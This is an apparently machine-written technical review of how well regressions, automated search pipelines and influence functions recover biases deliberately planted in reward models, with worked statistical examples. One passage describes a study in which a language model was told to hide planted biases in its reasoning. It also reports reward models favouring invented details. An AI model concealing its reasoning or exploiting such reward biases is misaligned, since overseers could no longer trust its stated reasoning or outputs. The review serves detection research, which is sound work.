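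Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features in the 160,800 pairs of hh-rlhf, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic. They then regressed the scores of two open reward models on these features, and they call each coefficient a "feature imprint". One model was trained on hh-rlhf, and the other was an earlier model trained only on other data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the model trained on hh-rlhf, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

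The earlier model partly serves as a clean twin, and the estimated effect of harmlessness moved in the direction that the dataset was meant to teach. But nobody knows the true effect of harmlessness on either model, so the estimate of 2.09 could be far off. It also comes from a minority of the data. With a constant for each prompt, only pairs whose responses differ in harmlessness help to estimate its effect, and GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of pairs as having no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

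*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known regression on choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 hh-rlhf pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters (roughly 72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

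Those small effects may partly reflect the method. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero, and the researchers set its strength using held-out data. A prior that improves prediction can still distort effect sizes. For example, suppose a marker truly adds 1.0 to the log-odds in otherwise even pairs. With their prior and 15,000 pairs, the most probable estimate would be about 0.84 if the marker appeared in only one of the two responses in 20% of pairs, and 0.40 if it did so in 5%. Planting a marker with a known effect would reveal this shrinkage.

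Both studies started from a fixed list of features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learn the list from the data. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference between two embeddings with about four active features out of 32. A language model then describes each feature in words. They regress human choices on each feature separately, controlling only for the difference in length. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate and Markdown formatting with a 19-point higher one. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure these features caused the choices. Their caution is justified, because a regression with one feature and length also picks up the effect of everything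 else that tends to come with that feature.

### Leaving out a correlated feature

Suppose a planted marker adds 1.0 points, each token (a word or piece of a word) adds 0.01 points, and responses with the marker are 50 tokens longer on average. A regression on the marker alone gives

1.0 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.5,

the same as the naive difference in means. Adding a column for length makes the regression compare responses of equal length, and the estimate returns to 1.0. The error is always the effect of the missing feature multiplied by how much more of it the marked responses have. It can also change the sign. If marked responses were 150 tokens shorter, the regression without length would give −0.5.

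Whether 1.5 is wrong depends on where the extra tokens come from. If the marker is a closing paragraph of 50 tokens, a script that inserts it also adds the length, and the reference effect is 1.5. The regression that includes length would then miss part of the effect. *Text-Transport* (2023) similarly distinguishes a feature's natural effect, which includes whatever usually comes with it, from its isolated effect. A short marker avoids most of this ambiguity.

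Quality is harder to measure than length, so controlling for a quality rating removes only part of the error. If marked responses are better by an amount worth 0.5 points, the regression without quality again gives 1.5. Suppose the regression then includes a quality rating, and 60% of the rating's variation among responses with the same marker status reflects real differences in quality, while 40% is noise. The estimate falls only to 1.2.

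Regressions on choices have a further problem. If they leave out quality, they underestimate the marker's effect even when a script assigns the marker at random. Suppose the marker adds 1.0 to the log-odds, and the marked response is better by 2 points in half of the pairs and worse by 2 in the rest. The marked response wins 95% of the first group and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. A regression that leaves out quality converts that 61% into log-odds of 0.45, less than half of the true effect. With random assignment, a regression on scores would recover 1.0 on average even without controlling for quality.

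### When the labeller misreads the marker

When a language model labels the features, its mistakes can shrink the effect that regression estimates. Suppose half of the responses carry the marker, and the model mislabels 10% of the responses with it and 10% of those without it. Then 90% of the responses labelled as marked carry the marker, as do 10% of those labelled as unmarked. The two groups differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 markers per response, so regression estimates a true effect of 1.0 as 0.8.

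The same error rate does far more damage when the marker is rare, because most of the responses labelled as marked are then mistakes.

| Responses with the marker | Share of "marked" labels that are right | Estimate (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 |

An error rate of 10% may be optimistic for vaguer features. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several language models judge which of two responses better fitted a written principle. When both judgments treated the principle as applicable, two different models agreed 73% of the time, and two judgments from the same model agreed 81% of the time. If errors are independent and equally common in both models, 73% agreement implies that each model is wrong about 16% of the time, which would shrink an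 effect of 1.0 to about 0.68. If the models share mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

Misreading one feature also distorts the coefficients of the others, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains for regressions in general. In the earlier example, the marker comes with 50 extra tokens. If lengths otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a regression with perfect labels gives 1.0 for the marker and 0.010 per token. With 10% of the labels wrong, it gives 0.73 and 0.012. Because longer responses are more likely to have the marker, the length coefficient absorbs some of the marker's effect. A regression that mixes exact word counts with a language model's impressions may therefore overstate the importance of length.

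So far the mistakes have been random, but a labeller may be more likely to see a desirable feature in a good response. Suppose half of the responses are good, being good is worth 2 points, and the marker is equally common in good and poor responses. The labeller wrongly sees the marker in 20% of unmarked good responses and misses it in 20% of marked poor ones. It is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.2. A marker with no effect would appear to add 0.4.

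*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found the same kind of reversal in a simulated drug trial, where the errors were in the outcome instead of the feature. The true effect was 1.0. Labels from an annotator with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but their errors depended on the treatment group, and their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. An annotator's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the regression will work.

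Random errors are easier to correct. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) ran a regression on synthetic data and recovered only 81–88% of the known effects because the predictors were noisy. Dividing by the predictors' reliability roughly corrected this. But the usual formula assumes that the error does not depend on the true value, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out that this assumption fails for categories. For example, a response with the marker can only be mislabelled as unmarked, and vice versa. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) offers a correction for this case that uses how common each true category is and how often the labeller confuses them. A script can supply both figures for a planted marker, but for a feature like politeness, researchers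 would have to estimate them from people's labels, which also contain errors.

### Two features that nearly always occur together

When a marker and another feature nearly always appear together, only the few responses with just one of them show which one matters. The estimates of their effects are still right on average but very uncertain. Researchers measure the problem with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one feature that the others predict.

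For example, suppose the marker and a numbered list each appear in half of 1,000 responses, and other factors give the scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two features are unrelated, the marker's effect has a 95% margin of about ±0.25 points. If they are both present or both absent in 95% of responses, the inflation factor is 5.3 and the margin is ±0.57. If they match in 99%, the margin is ±1.25, and even an effect of 1.0 could easily be mistaken for zero.

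Revel and colleagues follow common practice and remove features with an inflation factor above 5. In the 95% case, this rule could remove the marker. Lists would then get a coefficient of 0.9, even if they had no effect of their own, and the estimate would look reliable while identifying the wrong bias. Keeping both features would be better here, since a margin of ±0.57 is still small enough to detect an effect of 1.0. If nobody needs to know which of two overlapping features matters, another option is to keep both and report their combined effect, as Sharma and colleagues did for matching beliefs that the user states and matching beliefs that the user only implies.

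The amount of overlap varies widely between datasets. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regressed people's ratings of AI responses on two groups of features, and length had the strongest association. One group added 3.1 percentage points to the share of variation explained, the other added 3.6, and both together added 6.1, so the groups overlapped little. By contrast, *Content vs. Form* (2026) found that measures of style could account for about 98% of the variation in essay scores that measures of content explained. No regression on those essays could provide much evidence of whether the graders rewarded content or style.

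### When the marker is not on the list

A regression cannot estimate the effect of a feature that has no column. If the missing marker is unrelated to the included features, its effect becomes part of the error term. If it is related to them, their coefficients absorb some of its effect, as the list coefficient did above.

A regression can predict preferences accurately and still miss a feature. If a marker distinguishes the two responses in only 5% of pairs, and the response with the marker wins 73% of those that are otherwise even, including the marker adds at most about 1.2 percentage points to accuracy. The regression of Sharma and colleagues came within about one point of a large preference model's accuracy, so it could be missing a feature of that size. Two predictors with equal accuracy can also be right about different pairs.

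Learning the features from data helps only if the method can represent the marker. Semicolons might barely change a response's embedding, so a sparse autoencoder with 32 features could easily miss a planted preference for them. On average, Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on hh-rlhf. Some of the remaining improvement must come from things their features don't capture.

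### Designs that tell these failures apart

Experimenters can test for each failure with one reward model that has a planted bias and several sets of test responses. They use a script to choose which responses get the marker, and they know the true labels. The table continues the example, in which the marker adds 1.0 points to the reward.

| Marker in the test responses | Labels | Estimate without length | Estimate with length |
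|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Assigned at random | 10% misread | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| In responses 50 tokens longer | Exact | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| In responses 50 tokens longer | 10% misread | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| In responses 25 tokens longer | 10% misread | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The last row shows why relying on one design is risky. The regression without length gets exactly the right answer because two errors cancel, and correcting only one makes the estimate worse. Starting with random assignment and exact labels, then adding one difficulty at a time, would show how each affects the estimate.

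The same approach works for the other failures. Inserting the marker mostly into better responses tests whether the regression can separate the marker's effect from that of quality. Pairing the marker with a list in 95% of cases tests how the regression handles overlapping features. Deleting the marker's column from the regression shows which other features its effect is attributed to. If the experimenters instead tie the marker to length in the training data, the reward model may learn a different preference, so they need to measure the reference effect again.

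A marker whose effect depends on the prompt needs its own test. For example, a marker might add 2 points on how-to prompts and nothing on an equal number of other prompts, for a reference effect of 1.0. If the two responses differ in the marker in 60% of how-to pairs but only 20% of the others, a regression with a constant for each prompt gives 1.5, because pairs that don't differ in the marker get no weight. Effects that vary by prompt seem common. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics.

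### The closest tests so far

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) planted rules in preference data. In its method, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method then counts how many choices each principle predicts correctly and incorrectly, and keeps the principles with the best balance. This is closer to running a separate one-feature regression for each principle, without controls, than to the regressions above.

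The researchers made three datasets of 30 pairs, with 10 pairs for each of three rules. One dataset used arbitrary rules such as preferring cats to dogs, one used sensible rules such as preferring truthful answers, and one reversed the sensible rules. A language model that followed the recovered principles reproduced 87%, 92% and 84% of the choices in these datasets, compared with 38%, 100% and 0% without the principles. The method clearly found something useful in the first and third datasets. But the researchers judged by eye how closely the principles matched the true rules, and they tested the principles on the same pairs used to derive them. Each pair also illustrated only one rule, so the method never had to separate two features that occur together.

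Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned a small reward model on each of these datasets, and it reproduced every choice, but they used it only as an accuracy benchmark. They could have tested whether regression recovers a planted bias by inserting the markers by script and running a regression on the model's scores, though 30 training pairs are very few.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, later compared the recovered principles directly with the planted ones. They had GPT-4o rewrite 150 rejected responses to follow one of five principles, and treated the rewrites as the chosen responses. A language model then rated how similar the recovered list was to the true one, from 1 to 10. The original method scored 5.0 and their best version 5.4, while a list of unrelated principles scored 2.2. However, the true list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the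 rating is too crude to show how much of the true list the method recovered. Measuring how well a list reproduces the choices is not a good substitute, since Clifford and colleagues found that quite different lists can reproduce them equally well.

Researchers outside language modelling have fitted regressions to choices with known weights. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) simulated people's choices from 125 combinations of weights on three features. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) used only pairs that differed in at most two features, which makes overlapping features easier to separate and would be worth copying. Both papers used a formula as the reward, and the 2025 paper simulated choices with the same Bradley–Terry model that it used for learning. A trained reward model may respond to a marker more strongly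 in some responses than in others, and its scores may not be a weighted sum of the features a researcher lists.

The best evidence from trained reward models comes from an experiment that removed a bias instead of planting one. After their regression showed that LMArena users vote against refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. The regression had therefore found a feature that the reward model learned, and had identified its direction correctly. To check the size of the effect as well, they would have needed to know how much a refusal lowered the score in each model.

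## Whether search methods find a bias they were not told about

Regressions and rewriting tests measure only the features that somebody thought to list. Discovery methods are meant to find the others, but they have to identify a candidate feature before they can test it. Suppose a reward model has a planted preference for semicolons. Anyone who suspects this can check with a short script, but a discovery method starts with a set of responses and their scores, and semicolons are one of thousands of features it could pick out.

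Later tests cannot recover a bias that the method never proposes. A method that proposes 60% of planted biases and confirms 90% of those recovers 54% of the total, and perfect confirmation would raise that only to 60%. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a similar method to find biases in language models that make decisions such as approving loans. They describe this limit as inherent to any automated way of generating hypotheses.

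### From scored responses to a list of biases

The search method in Wang and colleagues' *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* needs only the reward model's inputs and outputs. They wrote 20 prompt topics, such as debugging Python code or interpreting a dream, and had language models turn each topic into many prompts. Six open language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

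Another language model, the proposer, then reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues don't tell it that they are looking for reward model biases, because it might repeat known biases from its training data. They also reverse the scores, so that the response the reward model scored highest appears to be the worst, and ask what the low-scoring responses have in common. This is meant to steer the proposer towards features people would dislike. A language model merges suggestions that mean the same thing, which leaves up to 64 candidates.

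To test a candidate feature, a rewriter adds it to sampled responses while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and a language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. The feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The definition calls for two rewrites, one with the feature and one without. Most sampled responses lacked the candidate features, so the researchers could save money by using the original as the version without the feature. With only one rewrite, any other improvement the rewriter makes counts as an effect of the feature.

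Next, the pipeline drops some of the candidates that the reward model penalizes or the judge favors, and keeps the 16 with the best combinations of a high reward model score and a low judge preference. A language model writes four variations of each, and the variations compete with their parents in the next round. With 64 initial candidates and four rounds of 64 variations, the pipeline considers 320 candidates per topic and passes about ten to validation. The search uses one rewriter to keep costs down, while validation uses three from different companies, tests the candidates on new prompts, and applies a statistical correction for the number of candidates. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and anything that people would not mind.

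Variation lets the search reach features that the proposer never suggested. One sampled response contained a typo, and the proposer suggested spelling errors. These lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 points, but the search kept the candidate, probably because the judge penalised spelling errors even more consistently. Its variations led to repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces, which the reward model does favour. This search appeared to do better than a single round of 320 candidates, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

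The judge makes it harder to test the whole pipeline on a planted bias. A good marker is something nobody has reason to reward, but the judge may not penalize it either. For example, the pipeline found that ending a response with "Hope this helps!" added about 0.9 points, but the judge chose each version half the time, so the phrase did not count as a bias. If an experimenter had planted that phrase, the pipeline would have found it and then discarded it. Experimenters could avoid this by grading the candidates before the judge filters them, or by replacing the judge with the clean twin.

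### The recall test

To estimate what the pipeline might miss, Wang and colleagues added known biases to the scores of an ordinary reward model. They chose three features that a script can recognise:

- an affirmative opening, such as "Sure" or "Certainly";
- section headers;
- bulleted or numbered lists.

The researchers used the same reward model both as the model under test and in place of the judge. Whenever a response had the feature, they added b points to its score in the first role and subtracted b points in the second, so the feature always created a difference of 2b between the two scores. They also added Gaussian noise to both scores to represent the effects of all other features. They then checked whether the proposer suggested the right feature.

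For affirmative openings, they kept b fixed and varied the noise. The proposer could still suggest the feature when the signal-to-noise ratio was very low. For all three features, they also compared topics that differed in the share of sampled responses with the feature. The proposer did best when a substantial share of responses had the feature and a substantial share did not, and much worse when the feature was very rare or nearly universal.

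The proposer probably has trouble with very rare or very common features because it reads the responses to one prompt at a time, and it can connect a feature with the scores only if some of those responses have the feature and others lack it. If half of all responses have the feature, 97% of groups of six will contain both kinds. This falls to 74% when 20% of responses have the feature, 26% when 5% do, and 6% when 1% do. The same holds in reverse for common features, so an opening that appears in 99% of responses is as hard to notice as one that appears in 1%.

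Other search methods face the same constraint. He and colleagues had RewardExplainer explain 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, then filtered and combined the explanations into six suspected biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. If 1% of responses had a marker and the pairs were random, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 50 pairs differed in it, which would leave the explainer with no evidence of the marker.

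Each point in Wang and colleagues' results comes from ten trials. Under the Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, ten successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%, eight give 49% to 94%, and five give 24% to 76%. A search method with a perfect result could still miss more than a quarter of such biases. The broad effect of frequency is believable, especially since there is a clear reason for it, but there are too few trials to trust the exact shape of the curve.

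### Has the pipeline missed anything obvious?

This test supports a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion from it that their pipeline probably had not missed any "obvious and pervasive biases" in Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model they studied.

The success with very noisy scores is the hardest result to interpret. Suppose the bonus is 1 point, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, and three of six responses have the feature. Even if the responses were otherwise equal, those three would have the higher average score only 62% of the time, so a proposer that relied on one group's scores would often be misled. Wang and colleagues accept that the proposer is not simply picking features that separate high scores from low ones. It may suggest affirmative openings because language models often use them and they stand out in any set of responses.

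If so, the test partly measures how familiar the planted features are. Openings, headers and lists are among the first things anyone would suggest. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted rules in invented datasets and asked language models to guess them from a description of the task, without seeing any data. For the simplest versions of two tasks, predicting college admissions and shoe purchases, the models scored above 50% on a measure of how much of the planted rule they recovered. For two others, predicting people's votes and personalities from their posts, they scored below 20%.

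Runs with b = 0 would show how often the proposer suggests affirmative openings when the scores contain no planted bias. If it suggested them in seven of ten such runs, suggesting them in nine of ten runs with the bias present would be weak evidence that it had detected the bias. Planting an unfamiliar marker, such as a semicolon or an even number of paragraphs, would be a stronger test because the proposer would be unlikely to guess it.

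Familiarity makes the result look too good, but testing only the proposal step could make it either too high or too low. In the full pipeline, a correct proposal can still be dropped during merging, selection, validation or the researchers' own check, but later variations can also produce features that the proposer missed. Of the 17 final candidates for Skywork-V2-8B, eight appeared in at most 2% of the sampled responses, a range where the recall test suggests that the proposer does badly. The variation step may well have found some of these, as it did with the triple spaces, but finding some rare biases doesn't show that the pipeline can reliably find a particular one.

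The researchers also added the bonus directly to the scores instead of training a reward model on corrupted labels, so every affirmative opening earned the same b points regardless of the prompt or the quality of the response. A reward model that had learned the preference might apply it only to some prompts, or extend it to other cheerful phrases. The proposer would then have to describe a less regular pattern, and it is unclear how much recall would fall.

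The test is encouraging about pervasive biases that involve familiar features, affect scores on most prompts, and appear in a moderate share of responses. It is less encouraging about a feature that nearly every response already has, although such a feature is also pervasive in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't rule out a strong preference for something that language models rarely write today, which could matter later because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more common.

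A better test would train reward models on corrupted labels, with both familiar and unfamiliar markers at several frequencies, and run the whole pipeline on each model and on an otherwise identical model trained on clean labels. It would also need more runs. With 32 successes in 40 runs, the interval would be 65% to 90%, which is still wide but enough to distinguish a good method from a poor one.

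### Grading an answer that is nearly right

A discovery method describes the biases it finds in words, so someone has to decide whether each description matches the planted feature. If the experimenters planted a preference for responses that open with "Good question" and the method reports "friendly tone", the description is related to the bias but doesn't identify it. Counting such answers as correct can double a method's recovery rate.

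Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured both versions in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. They made SynD5, a set of 300 problems in which a system must describe how two small collections of texts differ. For example, 60–100% of the texts in one collection might be about sport, while the same share of the other might be about art. The collections also differ in a more obvious way that the system should ignore, such as one being entirely in English and the other entirely in French. The system receives a goal, such as comparing topics, that indicates which kind of difference to report.

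GPT-4 proposed the differences. In some versions, a second language model, the validator, checked the proposals against the texts and selected the best one. Claude v1.3 graded the final answer as the same as the planted difference, related to it or unrelated. Under its instructions, "sports" was related to "sports team recruiting new members", but not the same.

| System | Same meaning only | Same or related |
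|---|---|---|
| With goal and validator | 27% | 53% |
| With validator only | 15% | 43% |
| With goal only | 8% | 24% |
| With neither | 5% | 24% |

Lenient grading raises every system's score, and the weakest system gains the most in relative terms. The best system is more than five times as accurate as the worst under strict grading, but only about twice as accurate under lenient grading. Vague answers are more likely to be right by luck, so a lenient recovery rate should be compared with the rate that guessing would achieve. Scores also depend on the grader. The best system's strict score fell from 27% to 23% when Zhong and colleagues used an older OpenAI model as the grader instead of Claude.

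Experimenters can compare descriptions and also test how a reported feature changes a reward model's score. In the invented example below, two reward models were trained to favour "Good question". Model A adds 1 point for that exact phrase and nothing for anything else. Model B adds the same 1 point, plus 0.8 points for any other praise of the question. A rewriter adds each reported feature to responses, and a script counts how often the rewriter used the exact phrase.

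| Reported feature | Rewrites with the exact phrase | Rewrites with other praise | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Good question" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Praises the user's question | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Has a friendly tone | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Uses short sentences | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Friendly tone" passes a rewriting test in both models, although neither rewards friendliness itself. If the experimenters drop the rewrites that contain the exact phrase, the effect of friendly tone in model A falls to zero, which shows that the phrase was responsible. In model B the effect falls only to 0.30, because some of the remaining rewrites contain other praise.

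The description "Praises the user's question" deserves different grades for the two models. It is too broad for model A, where the whole effect comes from one phrase. For model B, it describes what the reward model learned better than the planted phrase does, so a grader that looked only for "Good question" would wrongly mark it down. Before grading, experimenters can tell the two cases apart by using a script to insert other compliments and measuring their effect on the reward.

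A search method can also report a bias that is narrower than the model's actual one. Wang and colleagues' pipeline found that Skywork-V2-8B favours quotations attributed to a named official without a source, in answers about events that never happened. These quotations added 1.1 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter. The researchers suspected a more general preference and tested invented details of any kind, which added 2.5 points. They regard the original finding as a special case of this wider bias. If someone had planted the wider bias, a strict grader might have counted the original finding as a miss.

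The benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests whether methods can find causes planted in large tables of data, such as a discount that increases purchases only above a certain size. A single grade would mix up whether a proposed cause is true and whether it was planted, so the benchmark scores these separately. To judge whether a proposal is true, the evaluator changes the relevant variables in the hidden model that generated the data and checks whether the outcome changes as predicted. A true proposal counts towards precision, the share of proposals that are correct, even if nobody planted it, but it counts towards recall only if it matches a planted cause.

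The same approach would suit reward models, which have natural biases as well as planted ones. If a search finds a real preference for length instead of the planted phrase, that is a miss but not a false positive. For the planted bias, it seems best to publish the strict and lenient recovery rates together. "Friendly tone" should count as a recovery only in the lenient rate, because training the reward model to stop favouring friendliness could leave most of its preference for "Good question" in place.

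Near misses deserve more credit in the middle of a search than at the end. If a proposer suggests "friendly tone", the variation step has a reasonable starting point, and a later round might arrive at the planted phrase. Some leniency is therefore sensible in Wang and colleagues' recall test, which evaluates proposals. But a lenient success rate for proposals doesn't measure how often the finished reports identify the planted bias.

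### Recovery rates on other kinds of data

Benchmarks outside reward modelling contain far more planted rules than anyone has put in reward models. Their results suggest that search methods do well on simple patterns but much worse on complicated ones.

The invented datasets in *HypoBench* come closest to scored responses, because the method has to find the relevant features in ordinary text. Each text reflects hidden features, such as a student's maths grade or an opinion about taxes, and a simple formula or a decision tree turns those features into a label. Liu and colleagues multiply the share of true features that a method finds by its average accuracy in describing their effects. A method that finds three of four features and describes their effects with 80% accuracy scores 60%. A language model grades the answers, and in a check of 100 answers it agreed with people 89% of the time about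 whether a feature matched.

When the rule used one feature and there were no complications, the best language model scored 93.8% and the weakest 75.0%. When Liu and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels, the same two models scored 40.0% and 36.2%. Adding irrelevant features similarly lowered the scores, to 38.3% and 41.7%. Rules that combined two features were no harder than rules with one, but the best score on the most complicated combinations was 38.8%.

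Reward model scores resemble the noisy and cluttered versions more than the simple one, because most of the variation in score comes from the quality of the response, and every response has many features that don't matter. But a score carries more information than a yes/no label, which should make the search somewhat easier.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the college admission rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. Three of the four language models could still find the reversed rules when they were simple, but average scores fell below 15% as the rules became more complicated. This is further reason to doubt that methods that find familiar markers would also find unfamiliar ones, especially when the marker's effect depends on something else.

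These language models and the GPT-4 behind the SynD5 results are now old. *Searching for What Matters* used a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the results were still modest. Its benchmark contains 351 planted causes in 15 tables, each with 53–65 columns and at least a million rows. The best method, an agent that runs its own analyses, found 51% of the planted causes, and 47% of its proposals were correct. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 39%, and a language model that could not run code found 33%.

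The best method missed 172 causes. It overlooked the relevant variable in 53 of them. In the other 119, or 69%, it identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of its effect wrong. A similar error with a reward model would be finding that lists matter but not that they matter only in how-to guides. A table's columns are already named, but a method that reads responses has to come up with the features itself, so overlooked features probably make up a larger share of its misses.

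After this method accepts a finding, it subtracts the variation that the finding explains and searches what is left, so that strong effects don't keep hiding weaker ones. Without this step, it produced 69% more duplicates and its recall fell by 12 percentage points. A search of a reward model could do the same by estimating the effect of each confirmed bias and subtracting it from the scores before the proposer reads them again. A planted bias of moderate size would then be easier to see beside a strong natural preference.

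Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a language model by writing them into its instructions. They used 20 concepts, with a bias in each direction, and told the model either to hide each bias in its reasoning or to state it openly. Their pipeline detected 85% of the hidden biases and always got the direction right. All six misses occurred because a filter wrongly classified the bias as mentioned in the model's reasoning. The 85% is good evidence about how well the pipeline tests and filters biases, but it is evidence about how well the pipeline discovers them only to the extent that it came up with the 20 concepts unaided.

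Their proposer reads 30 of the inputs but never the decisions, so it can suggest only what seems likely to matter. The proposer for reward models reads scores, so it has a chance of finding something nobody would have suspected. Lai and colleagues restrict their search differently, by starting from a small set of known biases.

Repeating a search gives some idea of what a single run misses. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their search five times on one model that approved or rejected loans. The search found a gender bias in every run and a preference for good English in four. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. If two searches of a reward model each found ten biases and eight were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5. That estimate assumes that every bias is equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Two runs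 with the same proposer will tend to miss the same biases, so the true total would probably be higher.

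## Whether training data and model internals reveal a planted bias

Search methods use only responses and scores. The people who trained a reward model also have its training comparisons and weights, and a planted bias should leave evidence in both. Researchers have tested other methods for finding that evidence, but in the main tests they gave the methods examples chosen with the bias in mind. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether these methods would find biases that nobody suspects.

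### Tracing a bias to its training comparisons

Suppose someone gave one training comparison slightly more weight, retrained the reward model, and checked whether it got worse on a small validation set. Doing this for thousands of comparisons would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of comparison i = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on comparison i, which determines how training on it changes the weights, and g_val is the gradient of the validation loss. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive value means giving the comparison more weight in training would make the reward model worse on the validation set. If the validation set contains only judgements free of a particular bias, the comparisons with the highest values are the most likely to have taught the model that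 bias.

Min and colleagues tested this on reward models built from Llama-3-8B, an open language model, after corrupting labels in hh-rlhf. To plant a length bias, they made the longer response win in 20% of 15,000 comparisons, which changed 6.56% of all labels. To plant a sycophancy bias, they had two language models rate every response from 1 to 5. They then reversed labels where the winner was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of all labels. The validation sets contained 2,629 comparisons won by the shorter response and 171 won by the less sycophantic one.

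They scored each ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted comparison ranks above a randomly chosen uncorrupted one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. Two of the four baselines used the reward model's uncertainty about each label, and the other two measured how far a comparison's activations were from those of the validation set.

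| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted comparisons | 984 | about 625 |
| AUC, influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, best baseline | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Comparisons to read to find 80% of the corrupted ones | about 5,500 | about 7,800 |
| Share of those that are corrupted | 14% | 6% |

With an AUC of 0.711, an inspector reading from the top of the list would have to read just over half of the dataset to find 500 of the 625 corrupted comparisons. An inspector who read the same number at random would find about 330. Corrupted comparisons are more concentrated near the top of the list, but the average precision is still only 12%. Average precision is the share of comparisons read so far that are corrupted, averaged over each point at which the inspector finds another corrupted one.

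These figures may understate how well the method works, because some of the comparisons counted as false positives probably had bad labels in the original data. Min and colleagues also ranked the uncorrupted data and had four people, two of them authors, judge the top 100 comparisons without seeing the labels. With the length validation set, the judges disagreed with the original label in 47 cases, compared with 13 in a random sample. For sycophancy, the numbers were 55 and 33.

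The length result needs a simpler baseline, though. A script that flagged every comparison won by the longer response would catch all 984 corrupted ones. Its AUC would be about 0.64 to 0.70, depending on how often the shorter response won in the original data (between 33% and 43% of the time, based on Min and colleagues' figures). That is better than any of the four baselines, and the script needs no reward model. Influence functions still do better than the script, so they must detect something besides length, perhaps how poor the winning response is.

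### The validation set has to contain the suspicion

When Min and colleagues used a validation set of comparisons won by the longer response, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, about as far below chance as 0.800 is above it. The corrupted comparisons now helped the reward model on the validation set, so they fell to the bottom of the list. An inspector who suspected the wrong bias would therefore get a ranking that looked convincing but was useless.

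A validation set of about 50 comparisons was enough for good results, but it should resemble the training data. With 145 comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length was 0.620.

It is also unclear how biased these reward models were. Min and colleagues' published accuracies imply that the model trained on length-corrupted labels preferred the longer response in only 47% of validation comparisons, compared with 42% for the matching model trained on clean labels. A score-only diagnostic could correctly report that the model trained on corrupted labels slightly prefers short responses. The same figures imply that even the clean model agreed with the human labels just 49% of the time, which is strange after training on 15,000 comparisons and may point to an error somewhere. For sycophancy, the corruption changed the number of correct choices by 12 out of 321. The experiment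 is good evidence that influence functions can find corrupted labels, but weaker evidence that they can explain a strong bias in a finished reward model.

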